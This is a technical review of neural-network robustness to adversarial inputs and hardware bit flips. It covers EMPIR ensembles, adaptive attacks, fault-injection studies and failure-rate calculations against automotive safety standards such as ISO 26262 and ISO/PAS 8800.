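Rounding interferes with this calculation. Suppose a network stores activations between 0 and 1 in two bits, with levels at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Activations of 0.40 and 0.41 both become 1/3, so the slope there is zero. If every path from the pixels to the output passes through such a step, the whole gradient is zero and the formula leaves the image unchanged. Raising the activation to 0.51 would still change its rounded value to 2/3, and perhaps the network's answer. This effect, called gradient masking, can make a vulnerable network look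 immune.

An attacker can still estimate a low-precision network's gradient by running the network with rounding but treating each rounding step as a straight line when calculating the gradient. The estimate is not exact, but it often gives a useful direction. The attacker can also use attacks that need no gradients.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes warning signs of a weak test, such as a one-step attack succeeding where a many-step attack fails, or an attack failing even with no limit on the size of the change. Coarser rounding hides more of the gradient, so weak attacks could make a network seem more resistant as the number of bits falls, even if it isn't.

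### EMPIR and the attacks that defeated it

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) proposed an ensemble of networks with different precisions as a defence against adversarial inputs. The ensemble combines one FP32 network with two low-precision networks of the same architecture, trained from different starting weights, and takes a majority vote. The FP32 network is meant to keep accuracy high on ordinary images, and the low-precision networks to resist attacks.

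The extra storage is small. Two networks with $k_1$ and $k_2$ bits per weight add a fraction $(k_1+k_2)/32$ of the FP32 network's memory, which is 12.5% for two 2-bit networks and 18.75% for a 2-bit and a 4-bit network.

Sen and colleagues tested the ensemble with FGSM, PGD and two other attacks:

| Task | Version | Accuracy without attack | Average over four attacks | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
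| Handwritten digits | FP32 | 98.9% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| | EMPIR | 98.9% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | FP32 | 74.5% | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| | EMPIR | 72.6% | 26.8% | 13.6% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | FP32 | 53.2% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| | EMPIR | 55.1% | 20.9% | 11.8% |

The ensemble helped little against PGD on colour images, despite the average gain. On CIFAR-10, most of that gain came from one other attack, under which accuracy rose from 13.4% to 48.5%. The results also warrant caution. A 40-step version of FGSM with the same limit on pixel changes should have been the stronger attack, but it reduced the ensemble's accuracy only to 24.6%, compared with 20.5% under FGSM.

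*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-evaluates the CIFAR-10 ensemble. The researchers suspected gradient masking but found that EMPIR's code already estimated gradients through the rounding steps. They then ran PGD for 100 steps against the average of the three members' class probabilities. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a maximum pixel change of 0.031, compared with 0.1 in the original test.

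The original attack ran for 40 steps and used only the gradients of the members that voted for the winning class. The second evaluation changed both, so it does not show which change mattered more. The reported resistance came from a weak attack, even though the code had dealt with the obvious cause of gradient masking.

The same researchers tested another ensemble, whose training encouraged the members to give different probabilities to the wrong classes. Each change below builds on the ones before it:

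| Change to the attack | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Variety among an ensemble's members did not stop an attacker who could target all of them together, whereas a bit flip leaves the healthy members unaffected.

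*From Arithmetic to Logic* notes that the EMPIR work concerns input changes, not memory corruption. The design might still tolerate bit flips fairly well. In an ensemble of one FP32 network and two 2-bit networks, the FP32 network holds 32 of every 36 weight bits, so it would receive about 89% of the flips, and the other two could outvote it when they agree. But the 2-bit networks are less accurate on ordinary images, so losing the FP32 network could hurt the ensemble's accuracy.

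### Tests of both on the same networks

Tsai and colleagues trained small digit classifiers in several ways, then attacked the input pixels and the weights together. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, protected against changed pixels, but the resulting networks tolerated changed weights no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes worse. Training against changed weights did not reliably protect against changed pixels. Penalizing sensitivity to both kinds of change during training improved tolerance of the combined attack.

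These weight changes were small and deliberately harmful, unlike random bit flips or stuck bits. In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) used random faults that permanently set parameters to zero. As the share of faulty parameters rose from 50% to 90%, an adversarially trained network lost 26.93% of accuracy, while a network regularized with a penalty on large weights lost 1.14%.

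The comparison starts at 50% faults, so a small loss after that point may mean only that the network had already failed. It also compares adversarial training with regularization, which researchers often use to improve fault tolerance, so it does not show that adversarial training is worse than ordinary training.

Duddu and colleagues estimate fault tolerance from the gap between training and test accuracy. By that measure, a network that guesses at random would be perfectly fault-tolerant, because it would be equally inaccurate on both sets. In a convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, the gap was almost the same with ordinary training (8.0 points) as with adversarial training (8.9 points).

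Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) made the more direct comparison in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*. They trained a three-layer convolutional digit classifier with and without adversarial images, then set a growing share of its weights to zero. Once more than about 20% of the weights were zeroed, the adversarially trained network lost accuracy noticeably faster than the ordinary one. It had also trained for five more epochs, which could account for part of the difference.

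They then combined faults with attacks on adversarially trained networks, some of which they had first pruned:

| Weights pruned | Clean accuracy, no faults | Clean accuracy, 40% faults | Accuracy under PGD, no faults | Accuracy under PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% | 91.2% | 60.5% |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 91.3% | 81.1% |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% | 89.6% | 54.8% |

Faults reduced accuracy more under attack than on clean images. In the network with 40% of its weights pruned, faults alone lowered accuracy by 4.7 points and the attack alone by 7.1, but together they lowered it by 17.3, about 5.5 points more than the sum. The extra loss was between 3 and 9 points at all five pruning levels tested. A damaged network may therefore have less margin for difficult images, even if its accuracy on clean images still looks acceptable.

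Dangarikar and Merkel ran each configuration five times, and the average clean accuracy of 70.4% has a standard deviation of 31 points. The table therefore does not establish that moderate pruning improves fault tolerance, and Dangarikar and Merkel do not claim that it does.

Weights stuck at zero are also a poor substitute for bit flips, because setting a small weight to zero hardly changes it. A fault rate of 40% is far higher than particles or low voltage would normally cause.

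In the measurements by Geissler and colleagues, tolerance of bit flips and tolerance of disturbed images seem only loosely related. Random bit flips typically caused critical errors in about 1 to 3% of cases, but the networks differed in which disturbed images they could handle. The two classifiers were very sensitive to low contrast but handled noise and blur well, while the three detectors showed the opposite pattern. However, five networks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the classifiers and detectors performed different tasks.

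A better experiment on designs suited to small devices would compare four versions of the same classifier that use equal total memory, including check bits: one INT8 network with SECDED, one larger INT8 network without protection, three copies of one small network, and three different small networks. Researchers would measure each version's accuracy under bit flips, common corruptions, shifted data and attacks designed for that version, and then under bit flips combined with each of the other three conditions.

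Repeating this with 20 or more separately trained networks of each type would show whether the networks that lose the least accuracy to bit flips also lose the least to fog. The networks should have similar accuracy on clean inputs, since otherwise the better-trained ones could do well on both tests for that reason alone.

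## Whether the evidence suffices for safety-critical use

Most fault-tolerance experiments report accuracy after a chosen number of flips, but a safety engineer needs to know how often a complete device will fail dangerously. The engineer calculates this by combining the upset rate of a real memory chip with the critical fraction, then estimating what the protection misses. For cars, the strictest limit is one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours.

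### Targets for road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. Its second edition, from 2018, is still the baseline, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest.

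At ASIL D, the hardware has three numerical targets, which engineering guides such as *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5* explain:

- Hardware failures that violate a safety goal must stay below 10 FIT. A safety goal might be that the car never ignores a pedestrian in its path.
- The single-point fault metric must be at least 99%. It is the share of the total fault rate that is either harmless or under the control of a safety mechanism, such as a memory code or a voter.
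- The latent fault metric must be at least 90%. It concerns faults that do no harm alone but silently disable a protection, such as a broken ECC decoder that no longer corrects flips.

A part can meet one ASIL D target and miss another. Texas Instruments (2021) reports that the safety-related faults of an automotive communication chip, the TCAN1167-Q1, total 19.08 FIT, of which 3.67 FIT could violate a safety goal. The 3.67 FIT is well below the limit of 10 FIT, but the single-point fault metric is only $1 - 3.67/19.08$, or about 81%, which is too low for ASIL D. A car maker would have to add checks outside the chip to use it in an ASIL D function.

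ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends these rules to AI. According to ISO's description (ISO, 2024), it covers random hardware errors in AI elements, systematic errors, and outputs that are not good enough. The document sets no failure rate of its own. Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too much, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, a structured case, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, so this guidance may change.

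According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the trained model, while ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and the parts that do not use AI. A bit flip in a weight falls under both standards, because the memory is ordinary hardware but the effect of the flip depends on the model.

A designer still needs a numerical risk target for the network itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the vehicle's risk limit into targets for each AI component. The paper argues that this has not happened for cars at automation level 3, which drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others.

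The 10 FIT target also doesn't cover the mistakes of a healthy network. A classifier that is 99% accurate and processes ten images a second misclassifies about 360 images an hour. Most of these mistakes are harmless because the next frame often corrects them, but they are far more frequent than the target of one failure per 100 million hours. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends redundancy and robustness testing for them. A varied ensemble could support the safety argument on both hardware faults and the network's own mistakes, while three identical copies support it only on hardware faults.

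Less critical functions have looser limits, such as 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. For robots, *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a scale of safety integrity levels (SIL) that runs from 10,000 FIT at SIL 1 to 10 FIT at SIL 4.

Aircraft and spacecraft fall under different rules from cars, so a design that meets a car's target does not necessarily meet an aircraft's. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a report on design assurance for neural networks in 2020. The same chip also has more upsets at altitude because the particle flux is much higher there.

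### Flipped weights in four designs

The calculation needs an upset rate for a real chip. *Trikarenos* (2024) reports 18,786 memory errors in a neutron-beam test of a 28-nanometre processor, which gives a cross-section of $1.08 \times 10^{-14}$ square centimetres per bit. At the sea-level flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, this is about $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$ flips per bit per hour, or 140 FIT per Mbit.

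At that rate, a network of 5 million FP32 weights has about 22,500 bit flips per billion hours. If only the top exponent bit of each weight is critical, one flip in 32 is critical and the failure rate is about 700 FIT. The INT8 version has about 5,600 flips. Assuming, without a measurement, that 1% of them are critical, its failure rate is about 56 FIT.

Both miss the ASIL D target of 10 FIT, although INT8 comes much closer. A single INT8 device would have a bit flip about once in 20 years and a critical one about once in 2,000 years. A million such devices running continuously would have about 490 critical faults a year, compared with 88 at the target rate.

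The same INT8 network reaches a single-point fault metric of 99%, because 99% of its bit flips are assumed to be harmless. It would also meet the 100 FIT limit for ASIL B and C if nothing else in the device could fail. So whether an unprotected INT8 network suffices depends heavily on the function it serves.

SECDED corrects every isolated flip, so the uncorrected flips come mostly from multi-bit upsets. In Ma and Bloom's simulated strikes, these upsets accounted for about three quarters of all flips. If the memory has no interleaving and each uncorrected flip still has a 1% chance of being critical, the failure rate falls only from 56 to about 42 FIT. To get below 10 FIT, at most about 18% of flips may escape correction. A device that can quickly reload clean weights would have a lower failure rate, because SECDED can detect many of the multi-bit upsets it cannot correct.

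Separate flips that accumulate in the same word matter far less at sea level. The weights fill 625,000 words of 72 bits, including check bits. Even if the device ran for ten years without scrubbing, two independent strikes would hit the same word at an average rate of about 0.003 FIT. This double-strike rate grows with the square of the upset rate, so it can become important in orbit or at low voltage.

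Three voting INT8 networks have three times as many bits, but a failure now requires damage to two of them. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of critical faults in one member and $T$ the time between repairs. Two given members are both damaged within $T$ with probability $(\lambda T)^2$, and there are three possible pairs, so the failure rate is about

$$\frac{3(\lambda T)^2}{T} = 3\lambda^2 T = 3 \times (5.6 \times 10^{-8})^2 \times 8{,}760 \approx 8 \times 10^{-11} \text{ per hour}$$

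with one repair a year. That is 0.08 FIT, far below the limit. The formula assumes that the members fail independently and that the voter never fails.

| Design, 5 million weights per network | Weight memory | Flips per billion hours | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FP32 network | 160 Mbit | about 22,500 | about 700 FIT |
| One INT8 network | 40 Mbit | about 5,600 | about 56 FIT |
| One INT8 network with SECDED, no interleaving | 45 Mbit | about 6,300 | about 42 FIT |
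| One INT8 network with SECDED, bursts fully spread by interleaving | 45 Mbit | about 6,300 | below 0.01 FIT |
| Three INT8 networks, independent faults, yearly repair | 120 Mbit | about 16,800 | about 0.08 FIT |

On paper, interleaved SECDED protects stored weights against bit flips better than voting does, and it uses less than half the memory. The last two rows are not realistic estimates for a whole device, because they cover only stored weights.

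### How far the inputs can be wrong

The memory's upset rate alone can determine whether a design passes. With a critical fraction of 1%, the unprotected INT8 network needs memory with fewer than 25 FIT per Mbit to pass. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an SRAM rate equivalent to 4,800 FIT per Mbit, which would put the same network at about 1,900 FIT.

Choosing a newer chip does not guarantee fewer upsets. *Impact of Scaling on Neutron-Induced Soft Error in SRAMs* used a simulator called CORIMS to predict that upsets per device would rise six- to sevenfold between the 130- and 22-nanometre processes. But measurements in *Characterization of Single Bit and Multiple Cell Soft Error Events* showed that both single-bit and multi-cell upsets became rarer in smaller processes, and rarer still with FinFETs, the upright transistors of most recent chips. The decline has not been steady, however.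 Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER*, found that upsets per bit rose between 7 and 5 nanometres, then fell between 5 and 3. They also found that the rate at 3 nanometres depended exponentially on the supply voltage, so a designer who lowers the voltage cannot use a rate measured at the normal one.

The share of multi-bit strikes is just as uncertain, and the SECDED result depends on it. Ma and Bloom took their figure of one third from CORIMS results. If FinFET memory has far fewer multi-bit upsets, SECDED would work much better than in their simulations. If only 5% of flips escaped correction, the INT8 network would fail at about 3 FIT. Measuring the share is difficult because two separate strikes between readings can look like a single multi-bit strike. The test chip in *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) scans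 its memory millions of times a second so that researchers can match flips to individual particle hits.

The figure of 1% for the fraction of flips that are critical may be wrong by a similar factor. Tonetto and colleagues found an average of about 3% for software flips in INT8 classifiers, which would raise the result to about 170 FIT. The register flips they simulated were critical much less often, but those flips disturb the multiplier array, not the stored weights. Without protection, the INT8 network meets 10 FIT at this upset rate only if fewer than 0.18% of flips are critical.

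### Failures with a common cause

Three members on one chip are rarely independent. They usually share a power supply, a clock and main memory, and a failure in any of these can stop or corrupt all three at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If only 5% of each member's critical faults came from events that damage all three, these events would add about 2.8 FIT, more than 30 times as much as the independent faults in the calculation above. Adding a fourth or fifth member would hardly help, because the shared causes would remain.

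Physical separation reduces some of this risk. The CORIMS simulations predicted that one nuclear reaction can affect an area of more than a million bits, so a designer should keep the ensemble members' weights in separate memory blocks. Separate voltage regulators and clocks would help further, but buyers of a small module such as the K26 have little choice about these.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for software at ASIL D. Running three ensemble members in turn on one accelerator would be hard to defend as independent, and it may also be too slow. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) gives a typical limit of 33 milliseconds per video frame and a running time of 25.5 milliseconds for one object detector. Running three of those detectors in turn would take more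 than twice the limit.

The protection adds failures of its own. *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms* separates the active part of a safety mechanism, where a fault can violate the safety goal directly, from the passive part, where a violation requires a second fault. The combiner of an ensemble is active because its output is the decision. The timer that detects a stalled member is passive, as long as it does not exclude a healthy one by mistake. At 140 FIT per Mbit, the 4,255 label-changing bits in Gao and colleagues' combiner would contribute about 0.6 FIT. This is a small rate, but it is higher than that of the three networks under the independence assumption.

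The circuit that repairs an FPGA's configuration memory can contribute more. AMD's *Solution Reliability* estimates that its repair controller adds at most 3 FIT on single-die UltraScale+ chips, the generation used in the K26, and up to 23 FIT on one older, larger device. Even 3 FIT is nearly a third of the ASIL D limit for the whole function.

### The accelerator around the weights

Faults in the accelerator can make a network miss the target even with error-free memory. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial accelerator for small devices in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*. They assumed that ECC or parity protects all the memory, and injected bit flips into the registers of the circuit description while it ran two image classifiers and a speech recognizer, with more than 2 million flips for each network.

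The paper allots the accelerator a share of the 10 FIT in proportion to its area. The smallest version, with 32 multipliers, would take up about 12% of a self-driving computer, so its share is 1.2 FIT. (The paper prints 0.12, but its later figures agree with 1.2.) At 0.3 milliseconds per run, this allows one wrong result in about $10^{16}$ runs.

All four versions of the accelerator failed to meet their limits, even though Tyagi and colleagues did not count crashes. Larger versions were generally worse. The most vulnerable block was the traversal unit, which controls the order in which data reach the multipliers. It is about as large as the activation-function block, but its errors did far more harm, because an activation function often masks an error, whereas a faulty traversal unit can send many correct values to the wrong place.

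Tyagi and colleagues then estimated the effect of several protections:

| Protection | Extra chip area | Meets the ASIL D limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate the blocks and compare their outputs | about 100% | Yes |
| Harden every register against flips | about 60% | No, but close |
| Duplicate the most sensitive blocks and harden most others | 38% or 53% | Yes |

The paper gives the overhead of its protection as 38% in its abstract and 53% in its results. Both figures are much lower than the overhead of duplicating everything, and lower still than that of using three accelerators with a voter. However, duplication only detects an error, so the device needs time to run the network again. Adding 15% more area brought the error rate to about three times the limit, and reaching the limit took another 30%.

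This evidence strongly supports protecting a single network, because it is based on the circuit description of a commercial product and compares the result with a safety target. However, it assumes that faults in the weight memory can be ignored, and most low-precision research studies faults there. A complete estimate would have to add those faults to the ones already counted.

### A safety case built on activation limits

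Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to turn fault-injection results into a formal safety argument. This work came before their 2023 detector for both bit flips and disturbed images. The protection is range restriction. They express the risk from each type of fault $i$ as

$$\text{Risk}_i = P_{\text{failure}}\left[(1 - P_{\text{detection}}) + (1 - P_{\text{mitigation}})\right] \times \text{Severity},$$

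where $P_{\text{failure}}$ is the probability that the fault occurs. They treat that as a fixed property of the hardware, and give evidence for three claims: that the limits detect critical faults, that they correct them, and that the remaining errors are no more severe than before.

The evaluation used three FP32 image classifiers and 1,000 photographs from 20 classes. The limits were set from activations recorded on 143,000 training images, and no test image triggered an alarm without a fault.

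The detection experiment flipped a random bit for each image, 100,000 times per network. Between 1.8 and 2.4% of weight flips changed a correct label. The alarm caught about 99% or more of these, and almost every alarm about a weight was justified. For activation flips, up to 18% of the alarms in one network were false. The chance of a wrong label after a weight flip that raised no alarm was between 5 and 20 in 100,000.

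With these measurements, the four-design calculation would give the unprotected FP32 network a failure rate of about 400 to 540 FIT, close to the rough figure of 700. Errors that range checks miss would contribute only about 1 to 4.5 FIT. If the device could stop safely at every alarm, range checks alone would bring the failure rate from flips in FP32 weights below the limit.

Correcting the errors is harder. Geissler and colleagues flipped either one or ten sign and exponent bits in the networks' weights, testing 500 fault configurations on 1,000 images each. Ten flips made the unprotected networks misclassify at least half the images. Setting every out-of-range activation to zero reduced this to about 1% or less, as did Backflip, a method that estimates the original value from the size of the wrong one. The usual method, replacing out-of-range activations with the nearest limit, worked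 much less well because it leaves many activations at their maximum.

If the fiftyfold improvement also holds for single flips, the FP32 network would have a failure rate of about 8 to 11 FIT, which is at the ASIL D limit before counting any other part of the device. The test also includes only 500 samples of weight faults, regardless of how many images the network processed with each one.

To assess severity, the researchers retrained one network on traffic-camera images of 11 classes. They counted a mistake as dangerous if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, such as when the network labelled a pedestrian as a car or background. Without protection, up to 41% of the errors from weight faults and 78% of those from activation faults were dangerous. Range restriction reduced dangerous and harmless errors by about the same proportion. The most common dangerous error from weight faults was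 labelling a pedestrian as a car, and the two best methods prevented more than 99% of these mislabellings.

The argument has several gaps:

- It covers only FP32 and other formats with eight exponent bits. An INT8 network rarely produces the huge values that trigger the alarm.
- The limits come from a particular set of images, so a camera in a new place could cause false alarms or need wider limits.
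- Some faults turn the output into infinity or NaN. Geissler and colleagues leave these to a fallback system, such as a second classifier or an emergency stop. With ten flipped weights, two of the three networks still did this on more than a fifth of the images.
- They did not inject faults into the stored limits or the code that applies them.

These gaps don't invalidate the approach. A safety case consists of many such arguments, and the claims in this one are clear enough for an engineer to see which evidence is missing.

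### Whether masking should count

Whether the INT8 network in the calculation passes depends largely on the assumption that 99% of bit flips are harmless. Safety engineers disagree about whether a manufacturer should be allowed to claim this.

Chip makers already assume that some faults are masked. By default, Texas Instruments counts 50% of transient faults in SRAM and digital logic as safe in its estimates, but no permanent faults. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* notes that an upset in an FPGA's configuration memory causes an error only if the function depends on that bit, and AMD's estimation tool lets designers enter the share of essential bits in their own design. Using a measured critical fraction for a neural network extends this practice. With the 50% default, the INT8 network would have a failure rate of about 2,800 FIT instead of 56, and no one could use it without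 expensive protection that might prevent very few real failures.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that an engineer can treat the network as a part that may fail silently, and claim credit for a separate monitor that detects the failure and puts the vehicle in a safe state. The monitor is easier to verify than the network because it follows explicit rules. This works best when a safe state exists, so it suits a car, which can often stop, better than an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight.

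Critics reply that masking depends on the weights, the images and the faults chosen for the test, and is not a designed property. Tyagi and colleagues found that the ranking of vulnerable blocks changed with the network, and warned that a protection designed around a few networks may fall short for others. Tonetto and colleagues also found that the error in software estimates varied widely between networks. An engineer who counts 99% masking towards a safety claim has to show that it holds for the final weights, on realistic images, with faults that match the hardware.

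Retraining changes the weights, so the engineer must remeasure the critical fraction. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument and on re-training, re-validation and re-approval. A memory code does not have this problem, because it corrects a flipped bit in the same way whatever the bit represents. Three identical copies with a voter also avoid it. In a varied ensemble, retraining one member can change how often the others agree with it, so the engineer must retest the whole ensemble.

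A measured critical fraction seems reasonable evidence for a network that never changes after approval, if the engineer tests the real memory layout and allows a wide margin. Relying on it is much harder to justify for a device that keeps learning in the field, since each update would need a new test before the network could control anything.

### How much testing a small number needs

By the rule of three, an engineer needs about 3 million injections with no critical results to claim with 95% confidence that at most one bit flip in a million is critical. For 99% confidence, the engineer needs about 4.6 million. If one injection is critical, the engineer needs about 4.7 million in total for 95% confidence.

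In an INT8 network with 40 million weight bits, a critical fraction of one in a million means that only 40 bits are dangerous. ResNet-50 took 79 milliseconds per image on a Raspberry Pi 5. At that speed, testing 3 million flips on one image each would take less than three days, but testing each flip on 1,000 images would take about seven and a half years, or a month on 90 boards. The engineer would need to repeat the tests after retraining.

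Few designs need a fraction that small. The unprotected INT8 network needs a critical fraction below 0.18%, and about 1,700 injections without a critical result would support that. But if the true fraction is near 1%, about 17 of those injections will be critical, and more testing will not make the network pass.

Showing a rate of 10 FIT in normal use would take about 300 million device-hours without a failure, or 10,000 devices running for more than three years. Testing in a particle beam is far faster. The *Trikarenos* test delivered as many neutrons as the chip would receive in about 53 billion hours at sea level. The processor runs three cores in step and votes on their outputs. Voting corrected 13 core errors, and the researchers saw no unrecoverable faults. By the rule of three, the rate of unrecoverable neutron faults is below about 0.06 FIT. This is much better evidence than a simulation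 can give, and it supports triplication. However, the test covers only neutron faults, not ageing, a failing power supply or design bugs.

An engineer could test an ensemble or a protected INT8 network in the same way. The beam would hit the weights, the accelerator and the combiner together, in realistic proportions. To catch rare wrong decisions, the test would need varied images and a record of every output. The flux would have to be low enough that strikes do not cause errors faster than the device can repair them.

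### What engineers build

AMD's *Reliability Estimation* states that most FPGA designs include no protection against soft errors because they are so rare. This is sensible for a fruit detector, where one wrong label in 2,000 years does almost no harm. For products that need protection, AMD's *Understanding the Soft Error Mitigation Requirement* recommends giving each component its own share of the permitted failure rate.

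Self-driving cars more often run two copies of a computation than three. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes duplication as widely adopted in autonomous vehicles for detecting errors. Two copies need a third less hardware than the three used in triple modular redundancy (TMR), and when they disagree, the car can repeat the calculation or slow down.

Engineers have chosen full triplication where repair is impossible and radiation is intense. According to Ma and Bloom, the ECON-T chip for CERN triplicates the whole data path, not only the weights. The weight store also corrects itself, so bit flips do not accumulate between reloads. The designers tested the chip in a particle beam. They could take these measures because the network has only about 2,000 weights and they were designing the chip themselves. ECON-T does not control a vehicle, so its designers did not have to meet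 an ASIL D target.
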